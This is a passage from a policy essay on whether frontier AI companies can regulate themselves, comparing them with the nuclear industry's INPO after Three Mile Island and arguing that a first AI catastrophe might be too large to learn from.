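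AI's one clear advantage is its small number of frontier companies. Thomas expects a self-regulatory body for frontier AI to have perhaps a dozen members, far fewer than FINRA. A group that small can notice when a member breaks its promises, and each member's contribution is large enough to matter. But INPO worked despite starting with 54 paid-up companies, while the handful of companies that dominate CrowdStrike's market never formed a self-regulatory body, so small numbers help less than the other conditions do.

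### A first catastrophe too large to learn from

The nuclear industry could learn from Three Mile Island because both the industry and its people survived the accident. The 2023 statement that three AI chief executives signed concerned human extinction, which would leave no one to learn from it. In a less extreme version of this argument, Thomas says that if the companies' own warnings are right, some harms from AI will be irreversible and impossible to compensate for, so tests and safeguards must come before release.

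Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI accident about as serious as Three Mile Island, and a 2 per cent chance of one so large that no industry or government can recover from it. The smaller accident will probably come first, but there is about a one in six chance that the larger one will. An industry that waits for a founding disaster accepts that risk, even if it would learn the right lesson from every smaller disaster.

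The response to a smaller disaster could also come too slowly. In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (2026), the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, describes a "Lagging Brake", in which visible harm leads the public to demand oversight and eventually produces rules that work, but the rules arrive late because harms surface slowly. INPO needed about five years to gain its full authority. Reactors changed little in that time, but AI changes faster, and ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026.

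Sceptics can reply that AI is unlikely to cause an unrecoverable accident without causing smaller ones first, and the agent break-ins of July 2026 support this view. They may be right about the order, but smaller accidents would help only if companies acted on them, which nuclear operators failed to do before Three Mile Island. The size of the first AI catastrophe also does not change whether industries need a disaster before they regulate themselves, though it would make such a need more dangerous.
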